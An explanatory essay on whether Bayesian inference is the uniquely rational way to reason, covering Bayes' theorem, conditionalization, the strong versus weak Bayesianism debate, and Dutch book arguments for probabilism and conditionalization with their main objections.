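# Is Bayesian inference the only rational way to reason?

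## What Bayesian inference is and what is claimed for it

Bayesian inference is a method of reasoning under uncertainty in which a person assigns a probability to each hypothesis under consideration and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on probability was published in 1763, after his death. Statisticians use the method to estimate unknown quantities from data, and philosophers have built a theory of rational belief on it. Some advocates hold that it is the only correct standard for reasoning about anything uncertain. This is a much stronger claim than that the method works well, and philosophers and statisticians have argued about it for most of a century.

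### Credences and the probability axioms

People believe some things more strongly than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes someone who strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident of staying alive until his next conference talk, and is less confident that the talk will go well. Bayesians give each degree of belief a number from 0 to 1, called a credence. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain.

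To say how credences should fit together, take a list of possibilities of which exactly one is the actual one. A proposition is then a set of possibilities, namely those in which it is true. Write Cr(A) for a person's credence in the proposition A. The three axioms of probability are:

1. Cr(A) is never negative.
2. A proposition true in every possibility has credence 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, then Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B).

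Credences that satisfy the axioms are coherent, and probabilism is the norm that a person's credences at any one time should be coherent. It follows that credence in A and credence in not-A should add up to 1, and that nobody should be more confident of "A and B" than of A alone. But the axioms only restrict combinations of credences, so a man who is 99% confident that the moon is made of cheese, and 1% confident that it isn't, hasn't broken any of them.

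One more notion is needed, that of conditional credence. Cr(H | E), read "the credence in H given E", is how confident a person is of H on the supposition that E is true. The usual formula for it is

Cr(H | E) = Cr(H and E) / Cr(E), provided Cr(E) is not zero.

This formula gives the share of the credence assigned to possibilities where E is true that is assigned to possibilities where H is also true. Philosophers disagree about whether it defines conditional credence or is a further norm about it, but nearly all Bayesians use it.

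### Bayes' theorem at work

Bayes' theorem follows from that formula in two lines. Cr(H and E) equals Cr(H | E) × Cr(E). It also equals Cr(E | H) × Cr(H), since "H and E" is the same proposition as "E and H". Set the two products equal, divide by Cr(E), and the result is

Cr(H | E) = Cr(E | H) × Cr(H) / Cr(E).

Here H is usually a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. Cr(H), the credence in the hypothesis before considering the evidence, is the prior. Cr(E | H), the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, is the likelihood. The left-hand side is the posterior, the credence a Bayesian will have in the hypothesis after learning the evidence.

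Suppose that 1% of the people who come for a routine screening have a certain disease. The test detects 90% of the cases (its sensitivity), and it also comes back positive for 9% of the people who are healthy. A patient with no symptoms tests positive. How confident should her doctor be that she has the disease? Before the test there are four possibilities, and the figures just given fix the credence in each:

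| | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.0090 | 0.0010 |
| No disease | 0.0891 | 0.9009 |

The prior that she has the disease is 0.01, and the likelihood of a positive result if she does is 0.9. The overall credence in a positive result is 0.0090 + 0.0891 = 0.0981, so the posterior is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.0981, or about 9.2%. Many people find this figure surprisingly low, but counting patients makes it easier to understand. Of 10,000 people screened, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 891 also test positive. So only 90 of the 981 people who test positive have the disease.

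The same calculation is easier in odds. The prior odds of disease are 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as probable for a sick patient as for a healthy one (0.9 against 0.09). This factor of ten, called the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds to give 10 to 99. A second positive result would multiply them by ten again, to 100 to 99, or just over 50%, if the errors of the two tests are independent. If the first result had been negative, the credence in disease would have dropped from 1% to about 0.1%.

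The theorem also accounts for some habits of good scientific reasoning. When a hypothesis logically implies the evidence, the likelihood is 1 and the posterior is the prior divided by Cr(E). So the evidence raises the credence in the hypothesis (unless the prior was zero or the evidence already certain), and raises it more the less expected the evidence was. In 1919, for example, Arthur Eddington's expeditions photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and found that their light had bent, as Einstein's general theory of relativity implied. Physicists had found the bending of light surprising, and they took it as strong confirmation of the theory.

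### What the theorem leaves out

The doctor's calculation concerns only her credences before she sees the result. The theorem relates her credence in disease *given* a positive test to other credences she holds at the same time. It follows mathematically from the axioms and the formula for conditional credence, so anyone who accepts those must accept it. But it does not settle what she should believe tomorrow, once she has seen the positive result.

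Bayesians answer with a second norm, conditionalization. A person who learns exactly E should set their new credence in H equal to their old credence in H given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia breaks this into steps. First, the person drops to zero their credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out. For the doctor, these are the two in the right-hand column of the table. Then they multiply the remaining credences by a common factor so that they again add up to 1. The factor here is 1/0.0981, a little over ten, and it turns 0.0090 and 0.0891 into roughly 0.092 and 0.908. Last, they work out their credence in every other proposition by adding up their credences in the possibilities where it is true. Among the possibilities with a positive test, "no disease" was 9.9 times as probable as "disease", and it still is, because the result was positive in both and so gives no reason to shift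 credence from one to the other.

Suppose a doctor correctly calculates on Monday that a patient has a 9.2% chance of being ill given a positive test. On Tuesday she sees the positive result and becomes 50% confident that the patient is ill. Her credences satisfy the probability axioms on both days. On Tuesday they are 50% for disease, 50% for no disease and 100% for a positive test. If she has gone wrong, it is in how she changed her credences between the two days, and the axioms don't cover such changes. Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, made this point in 1967. A conditional probability is formally just a quotient of two probabilities, and it takes an extra assumption, which he called dynamic, to turn that quotient into a rule for learning.

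People say "apply Bayes' theorem" when they mean "conditionalize", but conditionalizing doesn't require the theorem. The doctor, for example, could have got her 9.2% from the table by zeroing and rescaling. The philosopher John Earman, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia follows here, holds that the two norms are what make the theory Bayesian, and he finds both in Bayes's essay.

### Four theses

"Bayesianism" can therefore mean several things, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the next. At least four theses often travel together:

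1. *Probabilism.* A person's credences at any one time should satisfy the axioms of probability.
2. *Conditionalization.* When a person learns exactly E, the new credence in each H should equal the old credence in H given E.
3. *Exclusivity.* Reasoning under uncertainty needs no other standard. Whatever is good about a piece of reasoning is good because it meets the Bayesian standard or comes near it.
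4. *Practice.* People should therefore reason in a Bayesian way, or as nearly so as they can manage.

A person can obey the first and violate the second, as the doctor who jumps to 50% does. Bayesians also don't all accept the same list. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey answers the question of what a Bayesian is with "Well, I'm one, for example", then adds that he doesn't count as one under the definitions that Hacking and others had given. Jeffrey kept probabilism but thought conditionalization was the right rule for only some kinds of learning.

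The claim that Bayesian inference is the only rational way to reason needs more argument, because a norm can be correct and still leave a good deal undecided. The man who thinks the moon is made of cheese has coherent credences, and he may conditionalize faithfully on everything he learns for the rest of his life. Calling his initial credences unreasonable requires a further standard, and many Bayesians do add norms for priors. Frequentists, the main rival school in statistics, judge a method by how often it would lead to error over repeated use, and they want that kind of reliability to count as well as coherence. Still, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bayesian epistemology aims to explain a wide range of good reasoning with little or nothing beyond the two core norms.

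The fourth thesis is about advice. *The Bayesian Mindset*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, is one example of the move from theory to advice. It starts from a family of theorems about expected-value maximization, which means choosing the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. According to the post, a person either acts like someone who does this or makes decisions that are inconsistent, self-defeating or odd in some other way. The post also notes that a person can act like an expected-value maximizer without writing down any probabilities. So a reader could accept all the theorems and still ask whether putting numbers on beliefs helps.

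Bayesians defend their theses with theorems about sure betting losses, rules for plausible reasoning, accuracy and dominated decisions. These theorems have different premises and conclusions, so each has to be matched with the thesis it bears on.

### Strong and weak Bayesianism

In 2017 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist distinguished weak Bayesianism from strong Bayesianism. Weak Bayesianism is the view that Bayesian methods are very often the right tool in statistics or machine learning. Strong Bayesianism is the view that they are the single correct way to do statistics, science and inductive inference in general. Nostalgebraist compared the strong view to the discovery of the "aspirin in willow bark". People chewed the bark for centuries before anyone knew what was in it, and on the strong view scientists have likewise been doing something Bayesian, knowingly or not, whenever their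 reasoning worked. Of the four theses, strong Bayesianism combines the first two with exclusivity. Weak Bayesianism resembles the practical thesis but claims less, and it needs none of the others, so a statistician can use Bayesian software because it gives good forecasts and have no opinion about rationality.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes spent much of his career defending the strong view. Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, begins with a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out through a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. The policeman concludes that the man is dishonest. This is a good conclusion, but it isn't a deduction, since the man might be the shop's owner, who was coming home from a masquerade without his key, found that a passing truck had thrown a stone through the window, and is rescuing his stock. Jaynes gives the form of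 the inference: if A is true, then B becomes more plausible; B is true; therefore A becomes more plausible. Bayes' theorem supports this inference, because whenever Cr(B | A) is greater than Cr(B), Cr(A | B) is greater than Cr(A). It also takes account of the policeman's experience. If such scenes happened every night and the man always turned out to be innocent, the police would soon learn to ignore them.

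Jaynes promised to replace ad hoc procedures with rules "determined uniquely by some very elementary – and nearly inescapable – criteria of rationality". The publisher's summary of his book calls the rules of probability "uniquely valid principles in logic". Uniqueness matters because, if only one set of rules meets the criteria, anyone who reasons by different rules must fail at least one criterion.

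Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, borrows a test case from Jaynes in *Beautiful Probability*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Two medical researchers try the same treatment in different hospitals. One decided in advance to stop after 100 patients, and the other decided to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%. Both happen to stop at 100 patients with 70 cures. A standard significance test can lead to different conclusions from the two trials, because it takes into account results that could have occurred but didn't, and those depend on the stopping plan. Under Bayes' theorem, the difference in stopping plans doesn't affect the conclusions. The data are about 8.7 times as probable if the cure rate is 70% as they are if it is 60%, and that ratio is the same in both hospitals because the stopping plan multiplies both likelihoods by the same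 number. Yudkowsky argues that a method that gives two answers here has either discarded information or done the wrong calculation.

Yudkowsky accepts that the exact Bayesian calculation is often infeasible. But he writes that any approximation "works to the extent that it approximates the ideal Bayesian calculation". Where it goes wrong, he blames its differences from that ideal. One of his examples is ordinary linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. It gives the same answer as a Bayesian who assumes bell-shaped errors, treats every line as equally probable beforehand and then picks the most probable line given the data. Regularized regression, which penalizes extreme coefficients and often predicts better, corresponds to starting with a bell-shaped prior over the coefficients. On Yudkowsky's view, the Bayesian account explains why these methods succeed, even though a statistician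 may have adopted them for other reasons.

### Laws and tools

Yudkowsky sums up his disagreement with his opponents in the motto "Think laws, not tools". A statistician who thinks in terms of tools picks whichever technique suits the problem and doesn't expect any one technique to always be best. Yudkowsky regards Bayesian updating as a law that defines the best answer a given prior and body of evidence allow, whether or not anyone can compute it. He compares it to the Carnot engine, an idealized heat engine whose efficiency no engine running between the same two temperatures can exceed. Nobody can use a Carnot engine to power a car, but its limit still applies to real engines, and engineers who know it can see where their own designs lose energy.

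Yudkowsky (2018) illustrates the distinction with a maze in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*. Every maze with a way through has a shortest path, whether or not walkers know it or care about it. For someone who wants only to walk as little as possible, the shortest path is also an ideal. But it isn't a recipe, because a walker at a fork can't simply choose the branch that lies on it. A walker with a poor memory can sensibly keep the left hand on the wall, which works in any maze whose walls connect the entrance to the exit. Even if the owner truthfully said that a right turn stays on the shortest path, this walker might still do better to turn left, because leaving the wall just once can mean circling a detached block of walls forever.

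Applied to belief, the fact about the maze becomes the claim that no way of revising credences has a higher expected score than Bayesian updating. The score rewards putting high probability on the truth, and the expectation is calculated from the reasoner's own prior. This law doesn't specify a method to follow, so someone who holds the exclusivity thesis in this form can accept a great deal of toolbox practice, including methods that look quite un-Bayesian.

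The essay grew out of an exchange on Twitter. David Chapman, a critic of the movement that formed around Yudkowsky's writings, had described rationalism as the belief in "one weird trick" that guarantees correct thinking. Julia Galef, who writes about reasoning, answered that one model is correct in theory, but that no single rule could approximate it in practice, and that people can look for many small tricks that bring them closer to it. Chapman thought the distinction between an ideal and a prescription might be the key to the disagreement. He then suggested that the crux might be whether it is good to have an ideal that nobody can reach, even in principle. The answer depends partly on how much computation it takes to find or approximate the Bayesian answer.

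### Whether anyone holds the strong view

Some readers of nostalgebraist's criticism replied that strong Bayesianism is a straw man. They said that no thoughtful Bayesian proposes to run Bayes' theorem on every problem, and that the distinction between laws and tools already answers the complaint. Nostalgebraist disagreed, arguing that the law presupposes a full set of hypotheses and the logical relations among them, which nobody can write down for most practical problems. There is therefore often no definite answer to whether a person has followed the law. Nostalgebraist added that putting a problem into the required form takes time and effort, and that whether to do so is itself a decision. One of these readers granted much of this and agreed that Bayesianism is not a complete theory of knowledge, but still thought it helpful in most hard problems.

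Richard Ngo (2020), in *Against strong bayesianism*, adopts nostalgebraist's definition and cites Yudkowsky's line about approximations as an instance of the view. He objects to the ideal, not to Bayesian statistics. In his dialogue, the literal-minded Alice tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She asks whether she should consider every sceptical hypothesis she can think of, or work out her credences to as many digits as possible, and each time Bob, the Bayesian, tells her not to be silly. His remaining advice is to start from base rates, keep updating and think of degrees of belief as probabilities, and Alice points out that frequentists care about base rates too. Ngo concludes that each of these habits should be judged on its own merits. A commenter replied with the Carnot engine comparison again, arguing that writing thermodynamic equations on the casing won't improve a car, but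 that a good engine designer knows them.

The LessWrong user tristanm (2017) explicitly defended the strong view in *One-Magisterium Bayes*. He argued for a single Bayesian framework against what he called tool-boxism, which he thought would mean giving up on any objective way of converging on the truth. In the comments, he allowed that Bayesian principles may be incomplete, but held that they never give the wrong answer in a domain where they meaningfully apply. TheAncientGeek replied that this doesn't guarantee the right answer, because somebody still has to think of the true hypothesis and Bayes' theorem offers no method for that. MrMind, who was on the Bayesian side, made a narrower claim than tristanm. He said that correct inference must approximate Bayes, but that correct reasoning also includes coming up with hypotheses and deciding what counts as evidence.

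Later critics have continued to read the claim broadly. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a post by a self-described frequentist, takes it to cover every problem of knowledge, including Einstein's search for general relativity. The post asks why coherence should take priority over getting closer to the truth as data accumulate, or over having one's 90% predictions come true 90% of the time.

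## The argument from sure betting losses

The oldest argument for coherent credences is that someone whose credences break the axioms of probability will regard each of several bets as acceptable, although together the bets lose money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the danger almost in passing in his 1926 paper "Truth and Probability". In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti identified people's credences with the odds at which they would bet, and called the credences incoherent if those odds allowed a sure loss. Both men were defending probabilism, and later philosophers extended the argument to conditionalization.

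### A pair of bets that must lose

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if A is true and nothing if A is false. Nora's credence in A is 0.75, so by her own reckoning the ticket is worth $75 on average. She should be willing to buy it for $75 or less, and to sell it for $75 or more. But Nora also has a credence of 0.30 in not-A, so she values a ticket that pays $100 if A is false at $30. Her two credences add up to 1.05, and a bookmaker sells her both tickets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these figures in its own example:

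| | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Buys "$100 if A" for $75 | +$25 | −$75 |
| Buys "$100 if not-A" for $30 | −$30 | +$70 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Exactly one of the tickets will pay, so Nora has spent $105 on a guaranteed $100. The bookmaker makes $5 without having any opinion about A. If her credences had been 0.60 and 0.30, he would have bought both tickets from her for $90 and collected $100 on one of them. He can make a sure profit unless her two prices add up to exactly $100.

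A bookmaker can exploit any other violation of the axioms in the same way. If Nora's credence in "it will rain or it won't" is 0.95, the bookmaker buys that ticket from her for $95 and collects $100. If she had a negative credence in something, she would pay people to take a ticket that can never earn her anything. If she gives 0.4 to the Greens winning an election and 0.3 to Labour winning it, but only 0.6 to one or the other winning, she will buy the two separate tickets for $70 in total and sell the combined ticket for $60. She must pay out on the combined ticket whatever she collects on the separate ones, so she loses $10.

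This is the Dutch book theorem: if a person's betting prices violate the axioms, some set of bets at those prices is sure to lose. The theorem is about prices, so getting from it to a norm for belief takes further premises. The whole argument runs as follows:

1. A person's credence in a proposition fixes the price at which they regard a bet on it as fair.
2. If those prices violate the axioms, some set of bets at those prices loses money whatever happens.
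3. A rational person is not open to a sure loss of this kind.
4. Therefore a rational person's credences satisfy the axioms.

### Why the argument needs a converse

Those premises don't rule out that coherent people face sure losses too, in which case becoming coherent would not protect people from them. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, compares this to warning people that they will eventually die if they violate some norm. The warning is true, but people who obey the norm will also die.

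In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem: if a person's betting prices obey the axioms, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The reason is simple when there are finitely many bets and possibilities. By Nora's own credences, each bet at her fair price has an expected value of zero. If her credences are coherent, the expected dollar value of a set of bets is the sum of the expected dollar values of its members, so the whole set also has an expected value of zero. An average of zero can't come from amounts that are all negative, so there must be at least one possibility in which she doesn't lose.

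Whether the converse holds depends on what counts as a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who bets against the claim that nothing is both red and green all over. This bet must lose, but the claim isn't a truth of logic, so the bettor could still satisfy axioms that require certainty only about logical truths. Hájek points out that philosophers have also built Dutch books against people who violate other norms, including norms about how credences change. A person whose credences are coherent today can therefore still face a sure loss from bets spread over time. So the converse theorem holds only for people who obey the other norms too, or only for a restricted class of bets.

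### Credences and prices

Credences and betting prices are less closely linked than the argument requires. Someone who hates the anxiety of gambling might be very confident of rain and still reasonably turn down a cheap bet on it. Large stakes weaken the link further, because people fear ruin. De Finetti therefore kept the stakes small, but Ramsey had already noticed that people have a "reluctance to bother with trifles".

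One remedy is to imagine bets that pay in utility, a measure of how much a person values each outcome, taking into account everything they care about. The difficulty is defining utility. The usual way is by a theorem of a kind that Ramsey pioneered in the same paper. Under such a theorem, if a person's preferences meet certain conditions (for example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water), their choices fit some set of utilities and coherent credences. But as Hájek points out, this is already an argument for probabilism, so anyone who accepts it no longer needs the betting argument.

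The argument also assumes that Nora has a single price at which she would either buy or sell. A more cautious woman might pay at most $60 for the ticket on A and sell it for no less than $80. At the extreme, she would never pay anything for a ticket and never sell one for less than the full $100, so no bookmaker could profit from her. In 1961 the statistician Cedric Smith showed that people with a gap between their buying and selling prices can violate the axioms and still avoid sure losses.

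Even someone who has a single price for every bet may not value two bets together at the sum of their prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with $4 in his pocket who needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets for the chance of a magazine to read on the ride, but he won't make both bets and risk having to walk home. In Hájek's example, the value of money plays no part. He is confident that Labour will win the next election and that his wife is in a good mood. But she hates his betting on politics, so if he bets on Labour he becomes less confident about her mood.

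These people reject the package principle, the claim that the value of a set of bets is the sum of the values of the bets in it. The Dutch book against Nora depends on this principle because she accepted the two tickets one by one. A defender of the argument could exclude cases in which bets interfere with each other. But then the argument would not apply to someone whose only incoherent credences were about such cases, and probabilism is supposed to apply to everyone.

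The principle is much less plausible when the set of bets is infinite. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagined that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden, and she wants above all to stay. For any one piece, she does better by taking it, whatever she does about the others. But if she takes every piece, she is expelled. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that a perfectly rational person can be open to an infinite Dutch book. This matters little for the three axioms, which need only finitely many bets, but it shows that choices that are good individually can be bad together without anybody having reasoned badly.

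### Absent bookmakers and sure gains

Nora needn't lose any money. There may be no bookmakers near her, and she can decline to bet if she meets one. Hájek observes that a traveller who goes to Venice could die a painful death there, while one who stays at home could not. That possibility alone is no reason to stay at home. The choice depends on how likely the bad outcome is and how bad it would be, and the same goes for the risk of meeting a bookmaker.

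Incoherence can also be profitable. Nora regards $75 and $30 as fair prices, so she is as willing to sell the tickets as to buy them. If a customer buys both from her, she takes in $105, pays out $100, and is $5 better off whatever happens. Hájek uses the name "Czech Book Argument" for the corresponding argument that people ought to violate the axioms because they could make a sure gain. It looks as strong as the argument that they ought to obey the axioms because they could otherwise suffer a sure loss.

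Hájek also found a solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. People accept bets that are better than fair as well as bets that are exactly fair. Suppose Nora's neighbour has coherent credences of 0.75 in A and 0.25 in not-A. She will buy the first ticket for $70, which is less than its fair price, and the second for its fair price of $25, so she gets a certain $100 for $95. Coherent people can therefore have sure gains too. But no finite set of fair or favourable bets, all offered at one time, can give the neighbour a sure loss, whereas such a set can give Nora one, so once favourable bets are included, only sure losses distinguish incoherent people from coherent ones.

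This solves the symmetry problem but not the problem of the missing bookmaker. Some philosophers have tried to solve the second problem by describing situations in which people must bet. Suppose Nora has to announce a price for every ticket, and an opponent who wants her money then decides which tickets she buys and which she sells. Announcing $75 and $30 would be foolish. But she can announce $75 and $25 without changing her beliefs, so the advice applies only to what she announces, and only while the game lasts.

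### The loss as a sign of inconsistency

Even if the betting losses were real and common, they would be a strange reason to change one's beliefs. In 1991, the philosopher David Christensen imagined a Bayesian Thought Police who torture anyone with incoherent credences. People would have an excellent reason to be coherent, but that would not show that incoherent credences are defective *as beliefs*, which is what a probabilist wants to establish.

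Ramsey's own remarks suggest a better reading, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms defended in several works of the 1980s. Nora's two tickets together guarantee her $100. She values that $100 at $100 when it is offered in cash, but at $105 when it is offered as two tickets. Ramsey wrote that the choices of a person like this would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", and he thought that absurd. On this reading, the bookmaker only illustrates this inconsistency. In *Why conditionalize?*, David Lewis (1999) points out that few such bookmakers exist and that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to bet. He argues that a Dutch book reveals that its victim holds "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction".

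This answers several of the earlier objections. It no longer matters whether Nora ever meets a bookmaker, or whether she would win or lose $5 if she did, because the fault lies in how she values the tickets. But the reply still relies on the package principle, since Nora values the pair at $105 only if she adds up her two prices. It also fits some violations of the axioms better than others. Someone who is 95% confident of a complicated logical truth, and has no other opinion about it, has evaluated it only once. Their failure to see that it must be true looks more like an oversight than a contradiction, and people with limited powers of reasoning can't help such oversights.

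The fault could lie in Nora's beliefs or in her preferences. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen (1996) considers someone who is more confident of P than of "P or Q". That person has plainly made an intellectual mistake, and Christensen finds it hard to believe that the mistake is fundamentally about preferences. He proposes instead that credences *sanction* certain bets as fair, whether or not anyone wants to make them. He later introduced a "simple agent", who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. He argued that if a simple agent's credences sanction bets that are bound to lose, those credences are flawed, and so the same credences are flawed in anyone else.

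The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the last step. The simple agent's loss comes from the credences and the preferences together, so the same credences might be harmless in someone who wants different things. It concludes only that if a person values options in the standard way, multiplying each prize by the credence in winning it, incoherent credences make that system of valuation self-defeating. This seems about right, and it matters because most people do rely on their beliefs to decide what risks to take, but it applies only to beliefs used in that way. It is also unclear why an incoherent person should accept the standard way of valuing bets, or how much of probabilism is already built into it. Partly for these reasons, some Bayesians have dropped the betting argument and defend the same norms by appealing to the accuracy of credences.

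### A losing plan for changing one's mind

Even when Nora's credences are coherent, a bookmaker can be sure of winning money from her if she plans to revise them by some rule other than conditionalization. Lewis worked out the argument in 1972 for a course handout. The philosopher Paul Teller published it the following year, crediting Lewis, whose own version appeared only in 1999.

Nora has a credence of 0.5 in E and a credence of 0.6 in H given E. If she learns E, conditionalization would have her adopt a credence of 0.6 in H, but she plans to adopt 0.5 instead. A bookmaker sells her two tickets. The first costs $60, pays $100 if E and H are both true, and is refunded if E is false. The second costs $5 and pays $10 if E is true. If E turns out to be true, Nora's credence in H becomes 0.5, so she is willing to sell the first ticket back for $50.

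| | E is true | E is false |
|---|---|---|
| Buys "$100 if H, refunded if not E" for $60 | −$60 | $0 |
| Buys "$10 if E" for $5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Sells the first ticket for $50 | +$50 | no sale |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

Each price was fair by the credences Nora had at the time. Only the $60 price needs explaining, because a bet with a refund is slightly unusual. Nora could put together the same bet from two ordinary tickets. Her credence in "E and H" is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so she values a ticket that pays $100 if E and H are both true at $30. She also values a ticket that pays $60 if E is false at $30. Together the tickets cost $60. They return her $60 if E is false, pay $100 if E and H are both true, and pay nothing if E is true and H is false. So her present credences commit her to a price of $60 for a bet she plans to sell for $50.

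The $5 ticket on E only spreads the loss over both outcomes. Without it, Nora would lose $10 if E were true and nothing if E were false. Lewis's original argument stopped there, having shown that she risks a loss with no chance of gain. If she planned to adopt a credence of 0.7 instead, the bookmaker would buy the refundable ticket from her for $60 and sell it back for $70, and with the same side bet she would again lose $5 either way. Only a planned credence of 0.6 leaves the bookmaker no profit on the exchange.

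This argument also needs a converse, and Skyrms (1993) shows that a strategy for revising beliefs is safe from sure loss if and only if it starts from coherent credences and follows conditionalization. The theorems make assumptions about the evidence. Lewis supposes that Nora can list, in full detail, every course of experience she might have, and that exactly one of them will come true. Gallow (2019) points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* that such assumptions are not trivial.

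Lewis also required that the bookmaker know nothing the bettor doesn't. If Nora learns only that a card is red, while the bookmaker peeks and sees that it is the queen of hearts, he can take her money, but that doesn't show a flaw in her reasoning. The argument therefore supports conditionalizing on all the evidence a person receives and nothing more, because that is the only rule whose violations a bookmaker with no extra knowledge can exploit.

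A person who understands the whole scheme might refuse the first two tickets, knowing what she will do later. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher raised this objection, and Skyrms replied by showing how a bookmaker could arrange the bets so that even someone who looks ahead would lose. Maher then argued that accepting a sure loss is not always irrational, but choosing a dominated option is. A dominated option never does better than some alternative and does worse in at least one case.

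### Disagreeing with one's future self

When Nora bought the tickets for $75 and $30, she held both of her conflicting valuations at the same time. In the argument for conditionalization, she holds one now and the other later, so it is harder to argue that she is inconsistent. If a ticket pays $1 when it rains, and Jack's credence in rain is 0.3 while Jill's is 0.4, anyone can buy the ticket from Jack for 30 cents, sell it to Jill for 40 cents and keep the difference. Together, Jack and Jill are open to a Dutch book, but neither is irrational. Christensen argued that a person's earlier and later credences may be like the credences of two people, who need not agree.

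Nora's case is worse than the couple's, because she now plans to respond to E in a way that conflicts with her present view of how E bears on H. Still, some people rightly expect to disagree with their future selves. In an example of Christensen's, a man has taken a drug that will falsely convince him within the hour that he can fly. Suppose his credence that he can fly is now 0.01 and will be 0.99. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from him for $1 that pays $100 if he can fly, and sell it back to him for $99 an hour later. The man loses $98 whether or not he can fly. He could avoid the loss by deciding now that he can probably fly, but that would be a terrible mistake.

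This man violates a principle called Reflection, which requires a person's present credence in a proposition, supposing that their future credence in it will be x, also to be x. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended it with a Dutch book of the same kind as Lewis's. Most philosophers think the principle is false as a general rule, and Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, calls the Dutch book argument for it fallacious. Forgetting provides a counterexample. A woman who had spaghetti last night knows that in a year she will have forgotten, and that her credence that she had it will then be 0.1, because she eats spaghetti about one night in ten. She has no reason to doubt today that she had it.

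Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, defends the argument for conditionalization even though the one for Reflection fails. Briggs argues that only some Dutch books reveal inconsistency, while others reveal self-doubt. The man on the drug rightly doubts his future judgement, whereas someone who plans to violate conditionalization is at odds with their own present opinions. The distinction is attractive, but Briggs doesn't define the relevant kind of inconsistency exactly. Accepting the distinction also means that a sure loss is no longer enough to show that someone is irrational, because it matters where the loss comes from.

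### People with no updating rule

Van Fraassen also pointed out a limit on what Lewis's argument can prove. His *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) tells the story of Peter, a Bayesian who is about to watch someone roll an unfamiliar die. Peter gives equal credence to ten hypotheses, on which the probability of an ace is 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If he conditionalizes, four aces in a row would make him about 87% confident that the next roll will be an ace. A travelling preacher then persuades him that hypotheses which explain the evidence well deserve a bonus. Under the preacher's rule, four aces would make him 90% confident.

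A friend sells Peter three tickets at prices that are fair by his present credences:

- $10,000 if the first four rolls are aces and the fifth is not, for $325.05.
- $1,300 if the first four rolls are not all aces, for $970.67.
- $300 if they are, for $76.00.

He has spent $1,371.72. If the run of aces fails to happen, he collects $1,300. If it does happen, he collects $300, and because his credence that the fifth roll won't be an ace is now 0.1, he agrees to sell the first ticket back for $1,000. Either way he gets back $1,300 and loses $71.72, a loss Peter could have worked out in advance.

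Van Fraassen accepts this as a decisive objection to the preacher's rule and to every other rule that competes with conditionalization. "But who says that we must commit ourselves to such rules beforehand?" he asks. The friend could design his tickets only because he knew that Peter would go to 90%. Suppose Nora has no plan for what to believe if she learns E. A bookmaker who sells her the refundable ticket for $60 needs her credence in H to fall below 0.6. If she ends up at 0.7, she will want $70 for the ticket, and his scheme fails. If he had bet the other way, a drop to 0.5 would have ruined it. He can't choose a set of bets at the start that is sure to beat her.

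Van Fraassen sees nothing irrational in a person who expects to think carefully when the evidence arrives, and perhaps to come up with a new hypothesis. He compares rationality to a legal system that permits everything it does not forbid, rather than one that forbids everything it does not permit. On his view, rationality does not require conditionalization or any other rule fixed in advance, but a person who does adopt a rule should adopt conditionalization.

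Lewis had already heard the objection in 1972, from the philosopher Gilbert Harman and a Princeton student named D. Kaplan. He conceded that a bookmaker who exploits someone without a rule needs to know more than they do, and that such exploitation proves nothing against them. But he replied that people who can't tell in advance how a given experience would change their beliefs are irrational in a different way. Van Fraassen thinks this assumes what is in dispute. Van Fraassen has the stronger case, at least as far as the bets are concerned, because a person without a rule doesn't face a sure loss. Lewis's reply therefore needs support that the Dutch book doesn't give it. Lewis also says that his advice is for a "severely idealized, superhuman subject". It may well be a defect in such a being not to know how it would respond to every possible experience, but no real person could list all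 those responses.

In an intermediate case, Nora has no firm plan but is 80% confident that learning E would move her credence to 0.5. The bookmaker can then sometimes protect himself with a further bet on whether her credence changes as she expects. So the argument can also apply to people who have no rule but have definite credences about their own future credences. Hájek claims that anyone who fails to conditionalize is open to a Dutch book, even without a rule, because a bookmaker might offer the right bets by luck. This is true if we treat what Nora will believe tomorrow as already settled. But she hasn't decided yet, and the bets that would cost her $5 if she moves to 0.5 would make her $15 if E is true and she moves to 0.7.

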